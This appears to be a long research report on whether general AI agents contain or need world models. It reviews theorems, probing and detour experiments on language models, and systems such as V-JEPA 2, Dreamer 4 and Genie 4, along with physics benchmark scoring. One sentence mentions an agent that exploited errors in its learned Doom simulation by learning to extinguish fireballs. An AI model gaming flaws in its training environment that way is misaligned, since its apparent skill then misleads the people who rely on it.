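Richens and colleagues describe learning a sufficiently good policy as "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. This is correct, but it doesn't mean the agent can use that information to answer new questions. For example, a robot could run on an enormous lookup table with one entry for every goal. For the nudging goals with P = 0.3, the entries would be "more than k" for k from 0 to 14 and "at most k" for k from 15 to 50. The robot would pass the test perfectly, and an outsider could infer that P is about 0.3 by comparing the 51 entries. But no entry contains that number, and the robot never compares entries. If its owner asked how far from the edge a glass should stand, and the table had no entry for that question, the robot couldn't use the outsider's estimate to answer.

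The probabilities can be recovered from this robot, but the robot does not represent them. Similarly, anyone who knows the distances can work out train speeds from a railway timetable, although the timetable doesn't list them. A probability is recoverable if some procedure, however roundabout, can compute it from the agent's choices. It is represented only if something inside the agent stands for it in a form that the agent's other computations can use. Planning requires representation, but the theorem establishes only that the probabilities are recoverable. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove a model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it.

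Real systems are probably less wasteful than the lookup table. Even in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the table would need about 100,000 entries for the 50-nudge questions alone, but 1,900 probabilities would be enough to generate them all. A neural network of limited size that had to answer every question might well end up storing something like those probabilities. This is a plausible conjecture about how networks learn, but not part of the proof.

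Some of the newer theorems concern the agent's internal memory. Nayebi considers two histories that end with the same observation but call for opposite bets. For example, a robot may have seen someone fill or empty an opaque jug, which now looks the same either way. Suppose tipping the jug spills water with a probability of 80 per cent if it was filled and 20 per cent if it was emptied. If the robot's memory is identical in both cases, it has to bet the same way in both, and on average it loses at least 37.5 per cent of the attainable success rate. A robot that does better must remember something about what happened to the jug.

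Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that move between environments without being told which one they are in. They prove that if two environments demand different actions in the same state, a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between them. That difference could be a single bit, such as whether a table is slippery, and they state that it does not make the transition probabilities decodable from memory. To prove that they are decodable, they also assume that the memory already contains enough to predict how well the agent would do at a set of one-step test goals. Since those test goals measure the transition probabilities, this assumption is close to the conclusion.

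An agent may also have a better world model than its choices reveal. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with an accurate world model but a poor planner would fail at many goals, so their procedure might miss the model. Researchers could still find it by examining the network's internal activity, and most of the evidence on language models comes from such work.

### What a lab can infer

The theorem supports the containment claim in that a sufficiently general agent's behaviour must encode accurate predictions of its environment. The objection that this is nearly circular has some merit, because the goals in the proof are bets about probabilities, and an agent that wins such bets is by definition good at prediction. Nayebi makes the related point that no theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. But the bets are also ordinary tasks, much like the maintenance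 robot's choice between repairing the machine and fetching help, and it is not obvious in advance that competence at such tasks is enough to recover every transition probability to within a known margin.

Richens and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion under the heading "No model-free path to general agents". They argue that the result removes a key motivation for model-free approaches and favours architectures with an explicit world model. The first point is reasonable if the motivation was to avoid learning how the environment works. But model-free learning is a way of training, and the theorem applies to the finished agent however it was trained. If a lab produced a general agent by reinforcement learning alone, the theorem would imply that the agent had acquired the relevant knowledge during training, and the lab's success would count against the construction claim. In the conference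 proceedings the paper was titled *General agents need world models*. The later title, which replaces "need" with "contain", is better because "need" suggests a component that somebody has to supply.

The assumptions also fit some work better than others. An environment where a glass can break violates the condition that every state is reachable from every other, because the glass stays broken, and nobody can repeat the nudge 50 times. The theorem therefore doesn't cover irreversible mistakes, just as it doesn't cover rare ones. Software fits the assumptions better, since an agent can usually restore a project to an earlier version and run the same command again. Even there, checking the competence condition requires knowing the best possible success rate for each goal, which is easy to compute for a simulation with 20 states but not for the jobs people give GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

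The most useful consequence for a research budget is that no choice of architecture can make up for missing data. If a general agent's behaviour has to encode how its environment works, the agent must get that knowledge from somewhere. According to Richens and colleagues, training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. So if text doesn't convey how a wet plate slips, a system trained only on text will not be able to handle wet plates reliably across many goals, whether or not it has a separate predictor. For a lab that wants a robot that can handle wet plates, the theorem is a reason to make sure that the training data contain the physics, but not a reason to prefer a purpose-built world model over a policy trained on the same recordings.

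## Testing whether language models have already learned a world model

The theorems do not settle whether an agent represents the probabilities that an outsider could calculate from its choices. Researchers can investigate this in a neural network because they can record every number it computes and test it in situations its training never covered. They have developed four main tests, and a network can pass one and fail another.

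| Test | What the researcher does | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Trains a small program to read the state of the environment from the network's internal activity | The information is present | Whether the network uses it |
| Intervention | Alters the activity so that the probe reads a different state | The network's behaviour depends on that state | Whether the state is right in unfamiliar situations |
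| Detours | Forces the network off the paths that were common in training | Its knowledge extends beyond familiar cases | Whether it can answer other questions about the same environment |
| New task | Gives a few examples of a new quantity that depends on the same state | The network applies the same knowledge to a new problem | Whether the knowledge is accurate enough for a given job |

Probing and intervention require access to the network's internals, so only the developer of a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra can run them on it. Anyone who can query a model can test it with detours and new tasks.

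### Reading the board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board and flip any of their opponent's discs trapped between their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, with no rules and no indication that the squares form a board. After training, the model's top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before.

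The model might simply have memorised the games. To check, the researchers removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, and retrained the model. The error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to tell from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only weight and add the numbers it receives, was wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares. A probe with one extra layer was wrong on 1.7 per cent. This more flexible probe might in principle compute the board from traces of the moves even if the network had not, so the researchers also tried it on an untrained copy of the network. It was wrong on about 26 per cent of squares there, which means that training had produced most of what the probe was reading.

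Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that a linear probe works after all if it is trained to predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black. A probe may therefore fail simply because the researcher labels the state differently from how the network encodes it.

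### Changing the board inside the network

To test whether Othello-GPT used this board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted its internal activity until the probe's output for one square changed. The list of moves still implied the original board. If the network relied on the represented board, its predictions should fit the altered board.

The predicted moves changed to match the altered board. In 1,000 cases where legal play could have produced that board, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. In another 1,000 cases where the altered board could never occur in a real game, the intervention reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. Memorisation can't explain the second result, since no game in the training data contained such a board.

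Balogh and Jelasity (2026) report a less encouraging result for chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 models on six collections of games and fitted a board probe to each. They compared the changes in activity that would improve the probe's reading with those that would improve the next move, and found almost no overlap. They also chose moves meant to confuse the probe. In at least 80 per cent of the cases where models trained on 16 million human games then replied illegally, the reply was also illegal on the board the probe had read out. The network often contained the correct position, but the choice of move did not depend on that position.

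This is good evidence that a successful probe can find something the network doesn't use, but weaker evidence that the chess models had no internal board that they used, because Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had to alter several layers, starting in the middle of the network, and their probes were less accurate at the last layer than just before it. A chess model might use a board in its middle layers and make little use of it by the last.

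Larger language models may not keep a running picture of the world as they read. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 70 billion parameters on short texts about objects in seven boxes. The texts included instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and the models were then asked what one box contained. In CodeLlama-13B, probes could tell whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 30 per cent, where guessing would give about 12. The model apparently collected the relevant facts only when it reached the question, instead of updating the contents of every box after each instruction.

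This method can give the right answer, but it has weaknesses. The models handled removal by tagging the removed object, which made them less likely to name it whichever box the question was about. This would probably cause errors if a second jar remained in another box. Tang and colleagues used the mechanism to predict several kinds of failure, confirmed them in the models' answers, and partly repaired them by cancelling the tag. However, the models had to answer immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning can list the contents of every box after each step, so the running state is in its notes, which this kind of probe wouldn't examine.

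### Taxi routes and forced detours

A network can make legal moves without knowing much about its environment. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

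Their main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan. They represented the street map as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links, and converted journeys between real pick-up and drop-off points into lists of directions. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks. All three proposed legal turns nearly 100 per cent of the time. Probes located the taxi correctly in more than 90 per cent of cases, and 97 per cent of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

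The researchers then compared pairs of routes that reached the same intersection with the same destination ahead. Both routes allow the same onward journeys, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after each. On a scale where a true map scores 1, the models scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the third model's directions, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They also took directions from the true map and added random errors at the same rate as the model's. The map drawn from these altered directions looked far more like Manhattan, so random errors can't explain the result.

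The incoherence mattered once the taxi left its planned route. At each turn, the researchers replaced the model's choice, with a fixed probability, with the legal turn it had rated least likely. The following percentages of journeys still reached their destination legally.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
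| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 turns. If each turn has a 1 per cent chance of a detour, about two-thirds of routes that long will have no detours (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). The first model completed 66 per cent of routes, so a single detour was probably enough to make it fail in most cases.

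The third model's training set was about 40 times as large as the first's, but that can't fully explain its better results. The second model was as large as the third and had 14 times as much data as the first, yet it did no better than the first. Random walks probably helped because they go everywhere, including places a sensible driver would avoid. Vafa, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they re-tested the Othello models. The one trained on random games coped with detours almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. A lab that wants a model to cope with the unexpected should therefore train it on clumsy and mistaken behaviour as well as expert demonstrations.

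Balogh and Jelasity set harder detours with a program that played chess against each model and always chose the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply. In ordinary test games, the models with the most training data moved legally at least 99.75 per cent of the time. But against the program, one of them, trained on human games, made an illegal move in about 38 per cent of games that began with familiar openings and in 86 per cent of those that began with 60 random moves.

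No ordinary opponent plays like this, so these figures exaggerate how often the models would fail in normal use. But a planner that searches a world model for the most promising action also tends to find the model's errors, as did the agent that learned to extinguish fireballs in the imitation of Doom. The hostile test is therefore probably more informative than ordinary play for a model that will guide planning.

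### Planets and the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his law also applied to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law of gravity.

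The researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predicted positions were almost perfect, explaining more than 99.99 per cent of the variation. They then trained it further on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet and had it predict the rest. If the model had organised its knowledge around Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. Its force predictions were poor, and when the researchers searched for formulas that fitted them, they found a different one for each of five sets of solar systems. In three of the five, the force didn't depend on distance. A simple method given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law all five times, so the task was feasible.

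The same study suggests that such networks instead learn which next moves are legal, without learning the full board. After further training to draw the Othello board, they often drew the wrong board, but one that allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. Training a network only to predict the next move does little to make it distinguish boards that allow the same moves, because the same predictions work for both.

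In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure with planets to how the network received its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It learned this only roughly, so it lacked the accurate positions it needed to calculate distances and, from them, forces. Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that it learned to correct small errors.

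They also varied how many past positions the network could see. Newton's law needs only two. If r is the planet's position relative to the sun, Δt the time between observations, and GM the strength of the sun's pull, then approximately

r(next) = 2 r(now) − r(previous) − GM × r(now) / |r(now)|³ × Δt²

A linear probe could read the force almost perfectly from the network that saw two positions (R² = 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit). For the network that saw 100 positions, the fit for the force fell to about 0.9, but a probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. This second network had learned Kepler's description instead of Newton's, and it predicted more accurately than the first.

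So a network that fails to learn Newton's law may still have learned something true about orbits. But an agent that acts needs a description that still works after it acts. When a spacecraft fires its engine, it leaves its old ellipse. A predictor that extends the ellipse will then be wrong, while one that calculates the force will be right again as soon as it has two new positions. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to cope better with unfamiliar cases, but they call this speculation. The original test measured whether a network would use the force for a new task, and their probes show only that the force is present in the network.

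### From small networks to general-purpose models

The networks for taxis, planets and chess had between 86 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and each was trained on only one kind of sequence. They are good for testing whether next-token prediction can produce a coherent world model, and the random-move version of Othello-GPT shows that it sometimes can. But they are poor stand-ins for general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude. A general-purpose model's training data includes maps, addresses, novels and traffic reports about Manhattan, and a single consistent map would help it to predict all of them. But that data may include far fewer taxi routes than the data for a network trained on nothing else.

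The direct tests of general-purpose models in these studies are small and already old. Vafa, Chen and colleagues gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers for each set about which further statements were allowed, and scored 0.21 where full consistency would score 1. Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and the force on it at ten of them, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the remaining points were poor. Multiplying each value by the square of the planet's distance from the sun gives the same number every time, so the models failed to recognise a case of Newton's law of gravitation, which was certainly in their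 training data. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked language models to act as the environment in text-based simulations by predicting the response to an agent's action. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the simulation's response exactly. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, three examples raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 65 to 77 per cent and GPT-5's from 35 to 67 per cent. Three examples can't teach a model how drawers and fridges work, so much of the improvement probably came from learning the wording of the simulation's replies. If so, the scores without examples understate what the models already knew.

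In WebShop, a simulated online shop, no prompted model exceeded 66 per cent. This may be because a model can understand online shopping without knowing which products a particular shop stocks. Li, Wang and colleagues found evidence for this explanation using a model they had trained to simulate WebShop. They let GPT-4o shop in the simulation, then repeated its actions in WebShop itself. Those actions succeeded only 56 per cent as often as GPT-4o did when it shopped in WebShop directly. When they started the simulation with real search results, the figure rose to nearly 100 per cent.

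That simulator was one of several they made by training models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on tens of thousands of recorded interactions. These models predicted more than 99 per cent of ALFWorld's responses correctly and remained reliable in rooms with new layouts. But a language model trained to predict an environment is a purpose-built world model, even if it began with text. Its accuracy shows that language models are a good starting point for building world models, but not that they had already learned the environment. The mix of training data mattered here too. For an environment of simulated science experiments, one simulator was trained only on GPT-4o's behaviour. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini chose actions in that simulator and they were repeated in the real environment, it achieved only 49 per cent of its normal success rate. The figure was 81 per cent for a simulator trained on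 the same amount of data from four different agents.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen team, applies the approach to seven kinds of environment, including terminals, software projects, websites and phones, using more than 10 million recorded interactions. The team reports that on its own benchmark, its model simulates these environments significantly better than leading general-purpose models. So in mid-2026 the leading models apparently still had much to learn about how computers respond to commands, even though text covers that subject unusually well.

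Even so, language models' predictions are already useful for some purposes. The survey *World Models* describes WebDreamer, which has a language model predict the result of each possible click before choosing one. It did substantially better than agents that acted without predicting results, but its predictions became much less accurate the further ahead it looked. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a language model predicts the results of AI research experiments. The model learns from records of earlier experiments in its prompt, without being retrained.

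*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, based on a planning task in which language models attempted impossible actions and lost track of the state, while an agent with an explicit world model behaved more consistently. The paper attributes the errors to next-token prediction, but cautions against generalizing from one controlled case to language models as a whole.

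### What general-purpose models have achieved without one

By late 2026, general-purpose models often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that month. The problem is one of the most famous in mathematics, and credit for the method is disputed. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI's help, followed in November. The models behind these results had no separate, purpose-built world model.

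A single counterexample refutes a claim of necessity, and here there are several. The construction claim is false for mathematics, theoretical physics and a large part of software work, unless its defenders require performance well above that of most experts in those fields. The results also count against the sensory-data claim for the same kinds of work, because the models trained mainly on text and code. They don't affect the containment claim, since the models may well contain implicit world models. They don't refute the efficiency claim either, because nobody knows whether a purpose-built model would have achieved the same results more efficiently, and the Qwen team reports that first training an agent to predict its environment improved its results on seven benchmarks.

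These achievements don't show that the models' knowledge is coherent throughout. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, or roughly 100 years of work by a single agent. With a program to check proofs, such a group can still succeed after many wrong turns. Similarly, a coding agent that can't predict what its program will do can run it and see. GPT-4 solved all the seating puzzles without a consistent view of which seatings were possible, and a stronger model may solve much harder problems in the same way. Incoherence may not matter to a lab that only needs the problems solved, but it matters more if the lab wants to use the model as a simulator or rely on it where nobody can check the answer.

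These results are weaker evidence about physical skill, because robots mostly lack that help. A problem in theoretical physics comes with its equations and quantities written down. A robot that picks up a wet plate doesn't know the friction between the plate and its gripper, has a fraction of a second to respond when the plate starts to slip, and can't undo the damage if it breaks. Knowing physics well is little help without an estimate of the friction. GPT-6 Astra's score on research calculations is therefore compatible with LeCun's view of robots. Attempts to control robots with general-purpose models test that view more directly.

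A lab can also run an inexpensive test of its own. It can show a general-purpose model the first second of several hundred recorded robot grasps, including some that ended in a dropped plate, and ask it what happened next. If the model predicts the drops about as well as a network trained on the robot's recordings, the lab has less reason to build a separate predictor. If it does well only on the successful grasps, it has the same weakness as the taxi model that produced the shortest routes.

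## How purpose-built world models work and how well they do

Suppose a general-purpose model can't predict which plates the robot will drop, so the lab trains a separate predictor. The predictor can be a latent world model, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, or a generative one, such as Google's Genie 4. Both work well enough for some jobs, but developers' published scores often don't measure what a robot needs.

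### Learning to summarise video

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe two stages of training. In the first, the model practised filling gaps in more than a million hours of internet video. The training program divides each clip into small patches and hides some of them. The encoder, with up to 1 billion parameters, turns the visible patches into lists of numbers, and a smaller predictor estimates the lists for the hidden ones. Training reduces

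error = | P(E(visible patches)) − Ē(complete clip) |

where E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Ē is a second encoder that supplies the correct answers. The program compares the two only at the hidden patches.

An encoder that gave every clip the same list would make this error zero, a failure that researchers call collapse. V-JEPA 2's training guards against collapse in two ways. The parameters of Ē are a running average of E's earlier parameters, so the answers change slowly. The training program also never adjusts Ē to reduce the error, so it doesn't move the answers towards the predictions. These measures make collapse unlikely but don't rule it out, because giving every clip the same list would still make the error zero.

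The other standard remedy, according to *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), is a penalty called VCReg. It raises the error when the encoder's outputs hardly vary between images or when many of them carry the same information, so a constant list no longer gives the lowest error. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) lists LeWorldModel among newer designs whose summaries stay stable and don't collapse.

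Complete collapse is easy to notice because the model becomes useless for everything, but a partial loss of information is harder to detect. An encoder that discards the film of water on a plate may still recognise plates, cups and hands well, but a planner that relies on it can't allow for the plate being slippery.

### Choosing a robot's next movement

For the second stage, Assran and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The recordings included failures and successes, with no labels to tell them apart. The new predictor takes the summary of the current image, the arm's position and a movement, and estimates the summary of the image a quarter of a second later.

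To make the arm grasp a cup, a person supplies a photograph of the gripper holding the cup. The rest is automatic:

1. The encoder summarises the photograph and the current camera image.
2. The planning program draws 800 random movements, and the predictor estimates the summary that would follow each of them.
3. The program scores each movement by the distance between its predicted summary and the summary of the photograph.
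4. It draws new movements similar to the best ones, and repeats this for ten rounds.
5. The arm makes the winning movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process starts again.

Each movement took 16 seconds to plan on one graphics card. The researchers tried the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. The arm always reached a target position. It grasped a cup in 65 per cent of trials and a box in 25 per cent. It picked up the cup and put it somewhere else in 80 per cent of trials, and did the same with the box in 65 per cent.

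The longer task had the higher success rate, which is odd because a robot has to grasp a box before it can move it. The tasks used different goal photographs, and with 20 trials, chance could have affected the results considerably. The percentages are good evidence that the method can work in an unfamiliar room, but they are too imprecise to show how reliable it is.

People also did some of the planning. In the timed tests, the program planned only one movement ahead. To move an object, the arm needed three photographs showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

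The predictor also handles uncertainty poorly. It gives a single answer, and its training minimises absolute error, so when outcomes vary it learns to predict the median. Suppose a fast grab spills a full glass one time in three. The median for each number in the summary is then close to the value for an upright glass, so the planner would treat a one-in-three risk of a spill as no risk. *VJEPA* (2026) predicts a probability distribution instead, which could solve this problem. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), researchers have so far verified that approach only in theory and in toy experiments.

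Most of the other 2026 successors bring V-JEPA closer to language models or to ordinary policies. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) describes VLA-JEPA, which adds latent prediction to a pretrained model of images and language, and JEPA-WAM, whose predictor starts from a Qwen language model. *Vision-Predictor-Action* discusses JEPA-VLA, which uses the V-JEPA encoder to process visual input for a policy. Such a policy can act at once instead of searching for 16 seconds. But if it never calls the predictor, the lab has used world modelling only as pretraining and no longer has a planner.

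### Generating a world one frame at a time

Video generators such as Sora and Veo produce all the frames of a clip together from a prompt. Odyssey, a start-up that builds world models, points out that this can't work when a user steers the scene, because the later frames depend on keys the user hasn't pressed yet. So an interactive model has to generate the frames in order.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) explains how Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind model of the video game Minecraft, does this. An encoder compresses each frame into 256 short lists of numbers. A second network receives the lists for the last 192 frames, the player's mouse and keyboard actions, and random noise in place of the next frame. It turns the noise into a prediction of the next frame's lists in four passes, and a decoder converts them into an image. The player responds,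 and the cycle repeats about 21 times a second on one H100 chip.

Dreamer 4 therefore predicts summaries too. Unlike V-JEPA 2's, its summaries must keep enough information for the decoder to redraw the frame, including details such as where the leaves are.

The design also explains why generated worlds are inconsistent over time. The network's input of 192 frames covers 9.6 seconds of play at 20 frames a second. If the player looks away from a wall for longer than that, the input no longer contains the wall, and when the player turns back, the model has to generate that part of the scene without any record of what was there.

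Google's Genie series has extended this period considerably. Genie 2's memory lasted about 10 seconds (TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3*, 2025), and Genie 3's worlds began to lose consistency after about a minute (WN Hub's *Genie's third-generation world models developed by Google tend to experience performance degradation*). Genie 4, which Google announced on 27 October 2026, keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes (The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*). Subscribers have had access since 18 November, but according to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始* (2026), they can currently explore for only about one minute at a time, and the camera responds with a delay.

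Users steer Genie 4 with keyboard controls and typed instructions to, for example, change the weather or add a character. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) describes how Gemini 3.8 Flash monitors the scene, divides a task into steps, checks whether each step has happened, and changes the plan if the user intervenes. A two-minute scene can therefore follow a sensible sequence of events even if Genie 4 could not have maintained one alone.

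Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes a robotics experiment in which Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan and sends the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the simulation runs. In the demonstration, a simulated humanoid robot played checkers. This is a convenient way to produce varied robot scenes, but a poor way to test a robot. If the caption describes the robot lifting a piece, Genie 4 may draw a successful lift even though the real gripper might have slipped. To test a policy, a simulator has to receive the motor commands and compute the result from them.

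Google DeepMind acknowledges that objects and visual details in Genie 4's worlds can drift over time, especially after several edits or when the user moves around. It also lists interactions between several agents as an unsolved problem and says the model can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. A robot practising single grasps may not be much affected, since a grasp takes a few seconds, but clearing a whole table takes longer than the worlds last.

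### Learning Minecraft without playing it

Dreamer 4 is one of the clearest demonstrations of practice in imagination. Its developers had it find diamonds in Minecraft, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent trained without playing the game, learning only from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. A robot lab faces a similar constraint if trial and error would cause too much damage.

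Training had three phases. First, the model learned to predict the recorded videos. Next, the researchers trained it to predict the players' actions as well, which gave them a cloned policy. In the same phase, it learned to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as obtaining a certain item. Finally, the researchers improved the policy with reinforcement learning inside the model. Each imagined episode started from a recorded situation, the model generated what followed, and the reward predictor scored it.

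Hafner and colleagues tested the finished agent in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of games and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. It did better than the cloned policy it started from, especially on the harder items. So practice in a learned model can produce skills that work in the real game. But only about one in 40 games with an iron pickaxe ended with a diamond, so the agent was still far from reliable at the full task.

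During the test, a fixed list of prompts also set the order in which the agent pursued items. It probably needed this help partly because training reduced the value of a future reward by 0.3 per cent per frame. At 20 frames a second, a reward one minute away is worth only 0.997¹²⁰⁰, or about 3 per cent, of its full value. Training therefore gives the agent little incentive to collect wood now for a diamond 20 minutes later.

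A less publicised result may be more useful to a robot lab. Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all the videos but supplied the recorded actions for only some of them. With actions for 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model gained at least 85 per cent of the improvement in prediction accuracy that it would have gained with actions for every hour. When they supplied actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscapes, the model still achieved about three-quarters of the improvement in two strange regions seen only in unlabelled video. This suggests that a lab's model could learn much of the physics from ordinary video, and that the lab could use its scarce robot recordings to teach the model what each action does. However, Minecraft's physics is much simpler than that of real objects such as wet plates, so the method may work less well for robots.

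### Four systems released in autumn 2026

| System | What controls it | Who can use it | Possible use for a table-clearing robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 4 | Keyboard and typed instructions | Google AI Ultra subscribers | Short practice scenes in many different kitchens |
| Atlas | Reference images and a camera path | Early-access customers | A 3D copy of a real kitchen for a simulator |
| PAN 2 | A written description of an action | Anyone, with weights and code | Comparing the likely results of plans written in words |
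| Odyssey-3 | Movement controls and typed events | Anyone, as a preview | A starting point for training a policy |

World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a model trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. Atlas attaches each image to a position in space, so its memory depends on place and not on how recently it saw something. This is close to the three-dimensional memory Li had called for. World Labs reports that Atlas can usually reconstruct a real scene faithfully from two or three photographs, and can generate a minute of high-resolution video along a chosen camera path. However, moving a camera doesn't physically affect the objects in a scene. Atlas can show the glass from behind, but the abilities World Labs lists don't include predicting what happens when a gripper knocks into it.

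PAN 2 starts from a scene and a written action and generates a video of the result. Like the first PAN, it predicts an internal state and then reconstructs the images from that state. MBZUAI argues that most video systems lack such a state and so can render motion without keeping track of the world. WAM reports advanced results on six aspects of physical intelligence, including whether objects persist and whether causes precede effects. Its report gives no scores. However, the weights and training code are public, so a lab can run PAN 2 on its own recordings, which is more useful than a ranking for deciding a research budget.

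Odyssey-3 learned from internet video, recordings of computer games with the players' keystrokes, and simulations of colliding objects, according to *Odyssey-3 генерирует физику в реальном времени* (2026). Odyssey attaches a separate controller to the model for each job. The company reports that a robot arm learned to grasp from a few dozen hours of demonstrations, and that 20 hours of data were enough to adapt the model to driving in India. Inc. Russia adds that the robots recovered from failed grasps although the demonstrations contained none. These examples are promising, but they come from the company's own demos, and the public preview offers only the interactive scenes.

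### What a physics score measures

IT之家's *66.1 分登顶* reports that Odyssey-3 Pro set a record of 66.1 points on Physics-IQ Verified when Odyssey released it on 8 October 2026.

The test uses films of 66 real experiments, such as falling dominoes or a ball rolling into a rubber duck, each shot from three angles. A model receives the beginning of a film and generates the next five seconds. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) compares the generated film with the real one in four ways. Three measure how much the moving areas of the two films overlap, based on where things move, where and when they move, and where and how much they move. The fourth measures the difference between the films' pixels.

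Even real experiments never turn out exactly the same twice, so the researchers filmed each one a second time. The score for a generated video is

score = ¼ × [ min(1, A/A₂) + min(1, B/B₂) + min(1, C/C₂) + min(1, D₂/D) ]

where A, B and C are the overlaps between the generated film and the first real one, and D is the pixel difference. The quantities marked 2 compare the second real film with the first. For example, suppose that two real films of a rolling ball overlap by 60 per cent and the generated film overlaps by 30 per cent on all three measures, with four times the pixel difference. The score is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25)/4, or about 44 points out of 100. A model that did as well as a second real film would score 100.

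Odyssey's score of 66.1 came from a single run in which the system generated eight videos for each experiment and a selection method picked one. Inc. Russia reports that the average over four runs without selection was 63.4, and that the benchmark's rules require four runs and a standard deviation for a result to count as a record.

Selection can raise a score a lot. If the eight videos for an experiment averaged 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, a perfect selector would get about 64. Odyssey's selector added less than 3 points, raising the score from 63.4 to 66.1. If it judged the videos without access to the real outcome, 66.1 is a fair score for a system that generates eight times as many videos. If it used the real outcome, the result is not a prediction. In either case, 63.4 is the better guide for someone who will generate one video and act on it.

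Rädsch and colleagues tested six other models, which scored between 25 and 35. Odyssey-3 is probably better than these, but the comparison isn't fair because it took a different version of the test. Odyssey-3 saw the first three seconds as video, while the other six models received a single frame and a description. Unlike video, a single frame can't show how objects are moving, such as how fast a ball is rolling.

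The way researchers prompt a model also makes a large difference to its score. In April 2026, OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 16 points with the benchmark's original prompts and 27 with clearer ones, partly because the clearer prompts stopped it from moving the camera. A single run with the original prompts in October 2025 had scored 41, so a product's score may be out of date within six months, even if its name hasn't changed. The ranking also changed when Rädsch and colleagues corrected unclear prompts and removed irrelevant movements from the films, with the first-ranked model falling to third.

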